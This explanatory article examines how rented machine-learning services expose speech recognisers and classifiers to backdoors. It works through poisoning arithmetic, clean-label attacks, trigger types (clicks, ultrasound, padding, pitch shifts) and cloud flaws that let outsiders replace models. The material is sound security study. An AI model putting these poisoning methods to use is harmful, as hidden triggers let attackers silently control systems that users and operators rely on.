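# Machine Learning as a Service and the Security of Speech Models

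## Speech models, rented machine learning and hidden backdoors

Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) means renting model training, adaptation, hosting or predictions from a cloud company, though usage of the term varies. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoor poisoning, used it for outsourced training, where a customer sends off a model design and a dataset and gets trained weights back. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, the typical case is a finished model that a cloud provider hosts and outsiders query. Speech customers use both kinds of service, as well as several in between.

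They rent mostly because of the amount of audio that training requires. A typical academic collection of transcribed speech holds around 1,000 hours. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed internet audio. According to its model card, OpenAI's later *Whisper large-v3* was trained on five million hours, four million of them transcribed by an earlier Whisper model. Alibaba's engineers used tens of millions of hours to train one component of their recogniser and about 20 million hours for the next stage, according to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026). They relied on several existing recognisers, including Whisper large-v3, to label part of that audio.

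The computing needed to train a speech recogniser costs far less when training starts from somebody else's model. Dang and Ngo (2026) compare the costs in *Polyglot-Lion*. MERaLiON-2-10B-ASR, a recogniser for Singapore's four official languages, took 120,000 hours of speech and 48 hours on 128 GPUs, about $18,862 at rental prices. Dang and Ngo instead downloaded a pretrained model (one that its makers have already trained on large general data) and fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller, specific dataset. They used 783 hours of public recordings and one GPU, for $81. Their average error rate was 14.85%, against 14.32% for MERaLiON. Both prices cover a single training run and exclude the engineers, and the $81 also excludes whatever Alibaba spent on the pretrained model. Still, a 233-fold saving is a strong reason to build on a stranger's checkpoint, the saved file of a model's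 weights.

Radford and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a complex process that can need an experienced practitioner, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives lack of skill and lack of computing power as the reasons users outsource. *SpeechGuard* (2026), a paper on defending speech recognisers, lists datasets, training and pretrained models as what users bring in from outside. The supplier of any of these can alter it before the user receives it.

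### From a sound wave to an answer

Suppose someone says "go" and a microphone records one second of sound. At the rate Whisper uses, the recording is a list of 16,000 numbers, each a measurement of the sound wave at one instant. In the first step, which involves no learning, software slides a 25-millisecond window along the list in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing. The result is a spectrogram, a grid about 100 columns wide and 80 rows high (128 rows in Whisper large-v3). A click lasting 20 milliseconds would appear in four or five columns.

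The grid goes into the speech encoder, which turns audio into numerical representations for later parts of the model to use. In Whisper, two small layers first halve the number of columns, so that each remaining position covers 20 milliseconds. A stack of larger layers then updates each position using information from all the others. In the largest version, the encoder outputs 50 lists of 1,280 numbers for each second of speech. A decoder then generates the transcript piece by piece, based on these lists and the text so far.

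That is speech recognition, the task of turning recorded speech into text. Its usual abbreviation, ASR, also stands for attack success rate in the security literature. Other tasks put something different after the encoder. Keyword spotting recognises one of a small set of spoken commands, so a final layer that scores each command is enough. Emotion recognition works the same way with labels such as anger or joy; *SPBA* (2025), a paper on backdoor attacks, groups such tasks together as speech classification. Speaker verification decides whether a voice belongs to the claimed person. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) separates this one-to-one comparison from speaker identification, which picks one person from a fixed list. Speech synthesis turns text into audio. Voice conversion, a related task that attackers have also used, keeps the words of a recording but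 changes the speaker's voice.

A voice assistant has to act on speech as well as transcribe it, and engineers build one in two ways. A cascaded system runs a speech recogniser and passes the transcript to an ordinary text language model. An end-to-end audio language model processes the audio directly through a speech encoder. In Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR family, which has this end-to-end design, an adapter network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can accept. The result is *H* = *A*(*E*(*x*)), where *x* is the audio, *E* the encoder and *A* the adapter. The language model then generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from *H*, a written instruction and the output so far.

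A transcript drops tone, emphasis and background sound. End-to-end models are attractive because they could keep this information, but they may not use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four such models with cascades, using the same language model in both where possible. When sorting news stories by topic, the model Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed almost perfectly, and when both got a story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. On emotion in television dialogue, where tone ought to help, the three models with downloadable weights scored between 30% and 44%, against 52% for a strong Whisper cascade. Noise hurt the end-to-end models more. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points on sentiment, while the strong cascade lost 2.6. All four end-to-end models are older than Alibaba's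 current family, so these scores are a poor guide to the newest systems.

The two designs also fail differently. In examples from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), one wrong word in a transcript caused errors in the rest of a cascade, while an end-to-end model often recovered the request from the sound. The end-to-end model also turned "rap" into "rock", an error that a correct transcript would have prevented. Transcripts also help with security because an operator can log and check them. An end-to-end model doesn't provide a transcript unless the operator asks for one, and that transcript comes from a model that may have been tampered with.

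### What a backdoor is

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a sound, a change to the signal or a property of the voice. The payload is the behaviour the attacker wants the trigger to cause.

An attacker could plant a backdoor in a command recogniser that steers a warehouse cart. Before training, the attacker picks 1,000 recordings of "go" from a training set of 100,000, mixes the same short click into each and changes their labels to "stop". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 1%. Training adjusts the model to match the labels, so it learns to classify "go" with the click as "stop". The cart then moves normally on "go" but halts when the click accompanies the command. The click is the trigger,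 and the answer "stop" is the payload. If the attacker had instead added the click to recordings of "stop" and relabelled them "go", the cart would keep moving when the click accompanied "stop".

Ye, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Fake the Real*, ran a similar experiment. Their assumed attacker is an employee of an MLaaS provider who can change recordings and labels but not the model's design or the training settings. Instead of a click, the trigger was a particular synthetic voice, created by voice conversion, so a listener would notice no added noise. They poisoned 1% of the recordings.

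Researchers define "data poisoning" differently. Gao and colleagues and *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) use the term only for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, and treat backdoors separately. Vassilev and colleagues count backdoor poisoning as one kind of poisoning. Their convention is more useful because poisoning is a method that can produce a backdoor. An attacker can also create a backdoor without altering the data. Gu and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can change the training settings or even set the weights by hand.

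Whatever the method, the attacker has to act during training and again when the model is in use, to supply the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data. This limits the attack, because someone who cannot get the click to the cart's microphone or into the audio file cannot trigger the backdoor.

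The same literature often discusses two other attacks. An adversarial example changes only the input to a model that was trained without tampering, exploiting what Gu and colleagues call "bugs in non-malicious models". Model theft, or model extraction, copies information such as a model's design or weights without changing its behaviour.

### Why a clean test does not find it

A customer who receives a trained model usually tests it on recordings that the trainer never had. Gu and colleagues write this check as *A*(*F*, *D*) ≥ *a*\*, meaning that the customer accepts model *F* if its accuracy *A* on the held-back recordings *D* reaches an agreed level *a*\*. Their attacker's model must pass this check but also answer differently from an honest model whenever the trigger is present. These aims hardly conflict, because none of the held-back recordings contains the trigger click, and adding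 more of them only tests the ordinary behaviour again.

A backdoor can be hard to notice from a model's accuracy. One command recogniser tested by Ye and colleagues scored 98.01% on clean recordings when trained without a backdoor and 97.59% when trained with one, a difference of 42 mistakes in 10,000 recordings. The customer sees only the 97.59%, which looks good, and has no version without the backdoor to compare it with. On recordings with the trigger, the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer 99.04% of the time.

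The customer could also try odd noises, but would find the trigger only by luck, since attackers have every reason to choose an unusual one. Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it would spoil the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious. In a warehouse, for example, a click that sounds like a closing door would be a bad choice. The backdoor also doesn't look like a fault from inside the model because, as Gu and colleagues point out, neural networks are meant to pick out properties of an input and treat them specially.

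### How researchers measure speech models and attacks

Word error rate is the standard score for speech recognition. Dang and Ngo give the usual formula, (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S* is the number of wrong words (substitutions), *D* the number of missing words (deletions), *I* the number of added words (insertions) and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "turn off the heating and lock the front door tonight", which is ten words, and the recogniser returns "turn on the heating and lock front door to night". "On" for "off" is a substitution, and the missing second "the" is a deletion. "To night" for "tonight" counts as a substitution plus an insertion. The total is four errors in ten words, or 40%.

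Half of those errors are harmless spacing differences, and the one that leaves the heating on is only a quarter of them. Radford and colleagues had the same problem with formatting. They standardised the text before scoring, and the error rate fell by up to 50% on several datasets. The score can also exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words. The model that Dang and Ngo started from had a word error rate of 139.96% on one Tamil test, which their fine-tuning cut to 39.19%. For Mandarin, which has no spaces between words, they counted characters instead. The measure is a weak indicator of tampering even when the test contains a trigger, because one flipped word in 1,000 ten-word sentences changes it by a hundredth of a percentage point.

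Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), an attack on speech classifiers, measures it as accuracy on the triggered test set, counting the attacker's label as correct. To measure it for the cart, a tester mixes the click into 200 recordings of "go" that were not used in training. If the model classifies 190 of them as "stop", the attack success rate is 190 / 200, or 95%.

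That count should leave out recordings that already contain the attacker's target command. If an attacker wants every command to be classified as "stop", a tester might add the click to 1,000 recordings spread evenly over ten commands. Of these, 100 already contain "stop", so even a model with no backdoor that made no mistakes would score 10%. The tester should exclude those 100 and divide by 900. For transcription, the tester must also decide whether the attacker's whole sentence has to appear or one changed word is enough.

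The false-activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still activate the backdoor, and a high rate exposes the attacker. Ye and colleagues found that speakers' unconverted recordings never activated their backdoor. Recordings converted to a voice other than the attacker's mostly failed to activate it too, although one such voice did so 12.13% of the time.

The false-alarm rate measures how often a defender's detector wrongly flags clean inputs as triggered. Even a low rate can make a real attack hard to find. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day with a false-alarm rate of 2% will flag about 200 clean ones. If an attacker sends one triggered request that day and the detector catches it, the defender still has to pick it out from about 200 false alarms.

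## Who controls what in each kind of speech service

A company that wants transcripts of its phone calls can send the recordings to a ready-made speech recogniser or adapt that recogniser with its own data. It can also rent machines to train a model with its own code, or run another organisation's model from a cloud provider's catalogue. The choice determines who could plant a backdoor and what the company could check afterwards.

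### Four ways to rent a speech model

With a fixed prediction API, the customer sends audio over the internet and gets text back. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* describes the current version of Google's service, in which the customer chooses a model name, a language and a few settings such as noise removal, and can add a list of words and phrases to listen for. Google calls that list "speech adaptation", but it only makes the model more likely to choose those words and involves no training. The customer has little to examine apart from the transcript. The API returns a number for each word, but Google warns that it "isn't truly a confidence score".

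The provider also decides when the model changes. In October 2024 Google updated its earlier recogniser, Chirp 2, without changing the model name, according to the release notes for Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text*. A customer who tested "chirp_2" that September was using a different model by November without editing any code. Microsoft uses its newest base model by default for every request.

In an adaptation service, the customer supplies data and the provider uses it to train its own model further. Microsoft's version, custom speech, accepts recordings with transcripts as well as plain text. The customer can compare word error rates before and after training, then deploy the result to an endpoint, a private address for sending audio to that model. Microsoft keeps the deployed model fixed until the customer updates it or it expires. According to Microsoft's *Custom speech model lifecycle*,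 a custom model expires two years after the quarter in which the customer created it. Batch jobs that use it then fail with an error, but the endpoint keeps working and switches to the newest base model, which the customer may never have tested.

Customers who train a custom speech model with Google pick the base model and the datasets. They need at least 100 hours of audio for training, with or without transcripts, and another 10 hours with transcripts for validation. Fine-tuning changes "a significant percentage of the original weights", according to Google Cloud's *Overview of custom speech models*. According to Google Cloud's *Train and manage models*, Google supplies the machines, runs the training code and then deletes the machines' resources, so the customer cannot examine them afterwards.

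Amazon Transcribe customers can train a custom language model only on text, up to 2 GB. AWS's *Custom language models* gives the example of climate research papers, from which a model may learn that "ice floe" is more likely than "ice flow". An attacker who poisons this text could make the recogniser prefer certain words, but could not make a click or a voice trigger them, because the customer's data contains no sound. AWS says the customer must create the custom model again to move to a newer base model.

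Google and Amazon still documented these products in mid-2026. IBM's newer speech models do not support acoustic customisation, and IBM told customers to stop using the older ones by 31 July 2023.

Managed training gives the customer much more control. On Amazon's SageMaker AI, a customer can use a built-in algorithm, bring their own scripts or supply a container, a package that holds the code and the software it needs. Amazon provides the machines and connects the customer's storage to the container. AWS describes this setup in *Train a Model with Amazon SageMaker*. A team could use a service like this to fine-tune Whisper with its own code. Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, has been part of a larger product since 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

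The last option is a model from a catalogue. Google's catalogue, Model Garden, offers Google's own models, including Chirp, alongside Anthropic's Claude and open models such as Llama, according to Digicloud Africa's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*. If the publisher has released a model's weights, a customer can download and study them, but this doesn't prove that the provider is running the same file.

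### Who controls each part

The table shows who normally controls each part of these four services. The last column lists attackers who could tamper with that part in at least one of them.

| Part | Fixed prediction API | Adaptation of the provider's model | Managed training of own code | Model from a catalogue | Possible attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | Provider | Provider for the base model; customer for any added audio | Customer | Publisher | Data supplier, rogue employee, credential thief |
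| Labels | Provider | Provider for the base model; customer for any added transcripts | Customer | Publisher | Data supplier, rogue employee, credential thief |
| Training code | Provider | Provider | Customer, unless they choose a built-in algorithm | Publisher | Rogue employee, dishonest provider, publisher, credential thief |
| Weights | Provider | Provider | Customer, on the provider's machines | Publisher, with a copy at the provider | Rogue employee, dishonest provider, publisher, another customer, credential thief |
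| Serving machine | Provider | Provider | Provider, unless the customer moves the model elsewhere | Provider | Rogue employee, dishonest provider, another customer |
| Updates | Provider | Customer chooses when, until the model expires | Customer | Publisher and provider | Dishonest provider, publisher, credential thief |
| What the customer can inspect | Transcripts | Own data, transcripts and test scores | Own data, code, logs and weights | Outputs, plus weights if the publisher releases them | |

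An attacker who supplies data needs the least access. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contributor who uploads a few poisoned clips to a public collection such as Mozilla's Common Voice, but cannot see the victim's model or influence how the victim trains it. Attackers who publish a pretrained model control everything until its release and nothing afterward, so any backdoor they plant has to survive whatever fine-tuning the customer does.

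A dishonest provider has the most power over a fixed API, where the customer controls only the audio they send. A credential thief logs in as the customer, so they have the most power in managed training, where the customer's account controls the recordings, the code and the weights. A company that moves from a fixed API to its own training code therefore relies less on the provider's honesty and more on the security of its own accounts, though it still relies on the provider for the machines.

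Another customer of the same cloud should not be able to access any of this, but that depends on how well the provider isolates its customers from one another.

The table leaves out attacks through software libraries. Even a team that writes its own training code builds on open-source packages. Gao and colleagues consider tampering with such packages to be the attack route that needs the least access and could affect the most victims. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the attacker adds a hidden training goal to a popular library, and the library's code then creates poisoned examples while the victim trains. The attacker never touches the victim's dataset, so inspecting the stored recordings would reveal nothing wrong.

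Li and colleagues also describe malware that changes a model's weights in a running machine's memory. A customer who checked only the saved checkpoint would miss this change too.

### How BadNets introduced the threat

In 2017, Gu and colleagues described the threat from outsourced training. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already sold cloud services for training neural networks. As a sign of demand, the researchers noted that the price of an Amazon machine with 16 GPUs had reached its maximum of $144 an hour two days before a major conference deadline.

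A backdoor would be easy to build with two networks, one doing the customer's task and the other watching for the trigger. But the customer specifies the model's design and would notice an extra network, so the attacker had to fit both jobs into the weights of the one network the customer had ordered.

Gu and colleagues first tried this with handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a trigger (a bright pixel or a small pattern) to the corner of each copy and changed its label. In one version, the model read more than 99% of triggered digits as the next one up. On clean images, the backdoored model had an error rate of 0.48%, slightly lower than the normally trained model's 0.50%. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

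The researchers then tested American traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker's design, the backdoored models classified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by a model without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and a backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

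The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when somebody else adapts the model. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model of American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish model built from a clean American one. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form, causing extra mistakes rather than one chosen answer. To strengthen it, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the American model's trigger-detecting neurons by 20 and repeated the retraining. Accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger.

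All of these experiments used images, and the networks were small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to speech models. The description of the attacker is still more useful. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before the model would learn the backdoor properly, and the strengthened Swedish attack required editing weights by hand. Both details matter for later speech research because someone who could edit only the training data could not have made these changes.

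### Could a provider's employee change only the data?

Speech researchers often assume a weaker attacker than Gu and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues' employee can access only the data, not settings such as the batch size and the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training. The employee in Zhang and colleagues' outsourcing scenario can access both the dataset and the training process. Both papers assume these levels of access, and a real provider could give its staff either level or a different one.

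It is reasonable for an experiment to assume a weaker attacker who can only poison the training data, because if that is enough to plant a backdoor, an employee with more access can plant one too. The assumption matters more when a customer is choosing defences. If the customer keeps a fingerprint of every training file and compares the fingerprints just before training starts, the check would detect edits to the stored recordings but not changes to the training program.

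Ye and colleagues' assumption fits people on the customer's side of an adaptation service well. To train a custom model with Google, the customer points the service at a storage folder and Google runs the code. Anyone who can write to that folder, such as a transcription contractor, one of the customer's engineers or a thief with a stolen password, can edit recordings and transcripts but not the loss function. In managed training, the assumption also fits someone who can access the storage but not the container with the code.

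The assumption that an attacker can tamper only with data fits a provider's own staff less well. The engineers who maintain an adaptation service's training program can change the settings that Ye and colleagues assume an attacker cannot change. Someone who administers rented machines might be able to alter a customer's program or replace the finished weights, unless the hardware prevents it. A dishonest provider has no reason to limit itself to changing the data.

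Even an attacker who can edit the data may be unable to carry out Ye and colleagues' attack, which requires converted recordings with false labels. Amazon's text-only service doesn't accept recordings, and a Google customer who uploads audio without transcripts supplies no labels to falsify.

The size of the training set also matters. One percent of Google's 100-hour minimum is one hour of audio, which one contractor could easily supply. An insider would need 50,000 hours to poison 1% of a collection as large as the five million hours used to train Whisper large-v3. These figures only illustrate the scale, because Ye and colleagues measured their 1% attack on models that classify commands and speakers, and a large pretrained recogniser might require a higher or lower percentage.

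Their setup is closest to managed training, where a customer supplies a classifier and a labelled dataset. It is much less informative about adapting a provider's transcription model.

### When one customer can reach another

Cloud providers run many customers' work on shared systems and rely on software to keep each customer's work separate. In 2026, companies and researchers disclosed several cases where that separation failed. Some exposed other customers' data, and others would have let an attacker replace a model.

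The latest incident involved Cloudflare's Workers AI, which hosts models for other companies. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that from 27 August to 9 September 2026, the service's language model GLM-5.3 could include text from other customers' requests in its answers. One group of GPUs processed each prompt and stored intermediate results in temporary memory, and a second group used these results to write the answer. To save time, the software wrote new results over old ones instead of clearing the memory between requests.

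The GLM-5.3 model on Cloudflare's Workers AI service accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, or pieces of text, but the memory on the first group of GPUs had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but expected SGLang, the open-source program running the model, to reject longer prompts. SGLang accepted them, and as a result 155 answers contained other customers' text. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to both the mismatch in the company's own settings and a bug in SGLang. Cloudflare fixed the problem on 9 September, after the security researcher Gadi Evron reported it. The leak exposed what customers had sent but didn't let anyone change the model.

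In September, Cloudflare (2026) also disclosed that its Containers product could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk. Researchers at the company Accomplish found the flaw, and Cloudflare has dealt with it. Containers is a general computing service rather than an AI platform, but a customer could keep recordings or model files on such a disk.

A flaw in Google's Vertex AI, made public in June 2026, is closer to a backdoor attack because it let an outsider swap a customer's model. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it in two versions of the software kit that developers use to upload models. The kit chose storage locations with predictable names, so an attacker could create one in advance and wait for the victim to upload a model there. The attacker then had about two and a half seconds to replace the file before Google's systems read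 it, according to Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models*.

The replacement could run code as well as give wrong answers, because many Python programs save models in the pickle format, which can run code when a file is opened. In Unit 42's tests, the researchers' code ran on the serving machine once the victim deployed the model. From there they could read model files from other deployments and map Google's internal systems. Testing the model before uploading it would not have revealed the problem, because the file was replaced after the upload.

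Google added a random element to the storage names and completed its fixes in version 1.148.0 of the kit, released on 15 April 2026. Developers have to install the new version themselves. Unit 42 did not confirm that attackers had used the flaw, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-2473*. However, that article appears to confuse two flaws, because the catalogue number it gives belongs to a separate bug that affected older versions.

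The older bug, in Vertex AI Experiments, also depended on predictable storage names. According to *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an outsider without an account could have used it to run code in another customer's environment, steal models or poison them. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists version 1.133.0 and later as protected. Google patched the bug, and customers didn't need to do anything.

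Excessive permissions can cause similar damage. In March, Unit 42 reported that Vertex AI by default gave a built-in service account more access than it needed. An attacker who controlled an AI agent on the platform could have used that access to reach sensitive data, as The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026) explains.

An isolation failure can also let one customer steal another's credentials. Vertex AI Workbench provides online notebooks for writing and running code, and a notebook can run under the identity of a particular user. In *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover*, the security company Tenable reports a way to steal that user's credentials that requires very little action from the user. The attacker could then change any recordings, training code or weights that the user was allowed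 to change, and the provider's systems would treat those changes as the user's own.

None of these disclosures involves a criminal using a speech backdoor, and the attacks by Ye and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are laboratory experiments, not incidents. But the two storage-name flaws in Vertex AI show that outsiders have had a way to replace models on a major cloud platform. An attacker could have used it to install a backdoored speech recogniser as easily as any other model.

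## Poisoned training recordings

Someone who supplies training data can plant a backdoor without touching the model, by editing some of the recordings, and usually their labels, before training starts. The victim then chooses the model's design, loss function and settings, and trains as usual. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this one of the most difficult scenarios for an attacker. It also covers the widest range of situations, from a borrowed dataset to an outsourced training job.

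### The arithmetic of a small poisoned set

Suppose a training set contains *N* examples, each a recording *x* with a label *y*. The attacker picks *P* of them, adds a trigger to each recording to make *T*(*x*), and replaces the label with a target label *t*. These altered pairs are the poisoned set, and the rest are the clean set. The poisoning rate is *P*/*N*.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack*, write the training objective as two sums. Training looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

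Σ *L*(*F*(*x*), *y*) over the clean set + Σ *L*(*F*(*T*(*x*)), *t*) over the poisoned set

Here *F* is the model and *L* is the loss function. The victim's program adds up the loss over all *N* examples, so the attacker doesn't have to change any code.

In a set of 20,000 one-second clips, with 2,000 for each of ten commands, a poisoning rate of 1% means that the attacker alters 200 clips, or three minutes and 20 seconds of audio. The attacker mixes a faint click into about 22 clips of each command other than "stop" and relabels them all "stop", which raises the number of "stop" labels from 2,000 to 2,200. Someone who checked 100 clips at random would have a 37% chance of picking none of the altered ones. If the checker did pick one, they would hear a word such as "go" on a clip labelled "stop", which looks like an ordinary labelling mistake.

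These experiments mostly use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an example's label. Suppose that partway through training the model gives the spoken word a probability of 98%, and gives "stop" a probability of 1% when the spoken word is something else. The 19,800 clean clips then have a loss of about 0.02 each, or 400 in total. The 200 altered clips have a loss of about 4.6 each, or 921 in total. So the altered clips are 1% of the data but cause about 70% of the total loss.

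All 200 altered clips contain the click and no clean clip does, so the model can reduce that loss by learning a single rule, that a click means "stop", instead of memorising 200 separate exceptions. If it learns this rule well enough to give "stop" a probability of 98% on the altered clips, the total loss falls from 1,321 to 404. The click is a shortcut because the model no longer needs the spoken word when the click is present. It still has to recognise words to keep the loss low on the clean clips, so its ordinary accuracy barely changes.

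Cai and colleagues saw signs of this shortcut inside a backdoored command recogniser. They plotted the features that the model computed just before its final layer for 2,500 clips. Clean clips clustered by word, but clips with the trigger formed a cluster of their own, whichever word the speaker had said.

### When the labels stay correct

An attacker who cannot change labels, or who worries that someone will check them, can add the trigger only to recordings that already belong to the target class. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. In the example, the attacker would add the click to clips of people saying "stop" and leave the labels unchanged, so anyone comparing the audio with the labels would find no mistakes.

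Poisoning is much harder when the clips keep their correct labels. The model already recognises the word "stop", so a "stop" clip with a click has a loss of only 0.02, and learning the click would hardly reduce it. Cai and colleagues similarly explain that the genuine features of the target class interfere with learning the trigger. Their two attacks on a ten-command dataset succeeded between 90% and 99.6% of the time with false labels and a 1% poisoning rate. With correct labels, the attacks needed a 9% poisoning rate, and their average success rates were 81% and 73%.

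That 9% could be a more serious obstacle than it sounds. If it refers to the whole training set, as the 1% does, an attacker on the 20,000-clip example would have to alter 1,800 of the 2,000 recordings of "stop". If it refers only to the target class, 180 would be enough. *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack on speaker recognition that also used 9% and succeeded 77% and 76% of the time. There the figure can hardly mean 9% of the whole set, because the datasets contain hundreds of speakers and no single speaker accounts for that much of the audio.

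Some triggers barely work when the poisoned recordings are correctly labeled. Ye, Zhang and colleagues report in *Speed Master* (2025) that their speed-based attack performs poorly in this setting.

### How altered recordings reach a training set

Developers of speech recognisers often collect recordings through crowdsourcing or from open repositories, and they need too many to check by hand (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020). *VENOMAVE*, the paper that makes this point, also cites a survey of 28 organisations in which practitioners ranked data poisoning as the most serious threat to machine learning systems. An attacker's options depend on whether they control only the sound or also the labels.

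A volunteer who reads assigned sentences for a public collection controls the sound but not the text. Publishers of complete datasets and commercial data vendors control both, and a vendor can also supply a large share of a customer's recordings. In *PBSM*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider this kind of supply chain, in which a manufacturer trains a voice-command model on third-party data.

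When developers scrape training audio from the internet, anyone who uploads a video can write false captions for it. But the uploader cannot be sure that a developer will collect the video, and the developer may discard captions that don't match the sound.

Some companies reuse customer calls for training. A caller can play a trigger during a call but normally cannot edit the transcript, so they are limited to a clean-label attack. This limit might not hold if software writes the transcripts, as it did for part of Alibaba's training audio. A caller who could make the software mistranscribe a sentence would get a false transcript into the training set without access to the set itself.

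The experiments in these papers used copies of standard datasets that the researchers had poisoned themselves, and none tested a real supply chain. They show what altered data can do, but not how easily an attacker could get it accepted.

### Added sounds and ultrasound

The simplest trigger is an extra sound. *Fake the Real*, by Ye and colleagues, describes two attacks from 2022 that add one, the first using birdsong and the second using everyday background noise. Cai and colleagues tested both attacks on four types of command recogniser, with 1% of the clips poisoned. The birdsong method succeeded 95% to 97% of the time and the background-noise method more than 99% of the time.

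People can hear these triggers. Ten listeners heard five clips from each attack, and none of the clips sounded natural to them. But a listener wouldn't necessarily suspect an attack, since many ordinary recordings have birds or traffic in the background.

How well an added sound survives depends mostly on its pitch. A digital recording can contain frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a clip with 16,000 samples per second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. A traditional telephone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, so it would preserve a low hum or a knock better than a high chirp.

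People cannot hear an ultrasonic trigger, but it is visible on a spectrogram and a filter can remove it. It also needs a high sampling rate. In their 2022 experiments, Cai and colleagues compared their own attack with an ultrasonic one, for which they had to use 40,000 samples per second because it would have failed at a lower rate. Whisper uses 16,000, so properly converting a recording for Whisper would erase an ultrasonic trigger, as would a telephone line.

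Strong ultrasound can get around this limit by leaving traces at lower frequencies in the recording, because microphones don't respond perfectly evenly. Zheng and colleagues built an ultrasonic attack on this flaw in 2023, according to *Speed Master*. A low sampling rate therefore protects well against ultrasound in a supplied file but less well against ultrasound played near a microphone.

### Changes to the recording itself

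More recent attacks apply an ordinary audio edit to the whole recording or to its end. The edit adds little or nothing that a listener would recognise as a separate sound.

The smallest of these edits is padding. In PaddingBack, Ye and colleagues lengthened each poisoned recording by 600 samples, which is 0.0375 seconds at 16,000 samples per second. The padding was either silence or a short piece copied from the recording itself. They tested the attack on speaker-identification models, poisoning 10% of the training data. It succeeded at least 98.8% of the time, while accuracy on clean recordings fell by less than one percentage point. Two common programs for finding speech in a recording did not detect the change.

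Padding is easy to add to a file but hard to deliver through a microphone, because the attacker doesn't control exactly when the victim's device stops recording. On a telephone call, the service decides where the recording ends. Background noise would also fill the silence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an over-the-air attack would need additional training. Resampling should keep the padding's duration, but software that crops every clip to a fixed length could remove the padding.

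In their 2022 attack, Cai and colleagues raised the pitch of the whole recording by five semitones, which makes every frequency about a third higher. They also inserted a very short, sharp sound next to the loudest part, where the speech makes it hard to hear. They trained on nine-tenths of 23,682 clips of ten commands, a training set close in size to the one in the worked example. With less than 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded almost 90% of the time on average across three models. Of 20 volunteers, 19 found the altered clips natural and intelligible, and none noticed the inserted sound.

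The experiment also showed why the trigger has two parts. Sharp sounds and ultrasonic pulses worked well against a model that looks for local patterns, but almost failed at low poisoning rates against one with a layer that tracks sequences over time. The change in pitch worked better in that case. An attacker who supplies data doesn't know which design the victim will choose, so a combined trigger is more likely to work.

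Triggers that are harder to notice are also harder for the model to learn. In 2023, Cai and colleagues tested a change in pitch alone. A change of one semitone succeeded 5% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and a change of five semitones succeeded 73% to 86% of the time. Adding the short high-pitched sound raised the rates to between 90% and 96%. When the researchers played the complete trigger through computer speakers to a smartphone half a metre away, the average success rate fell to 53%. They suggest that the phone failed to capture the high-pitched part. A telephone line might also lose it, and lossy compression often discards sounds that louder ones mask. The change in pitch would be more likely to survive both.

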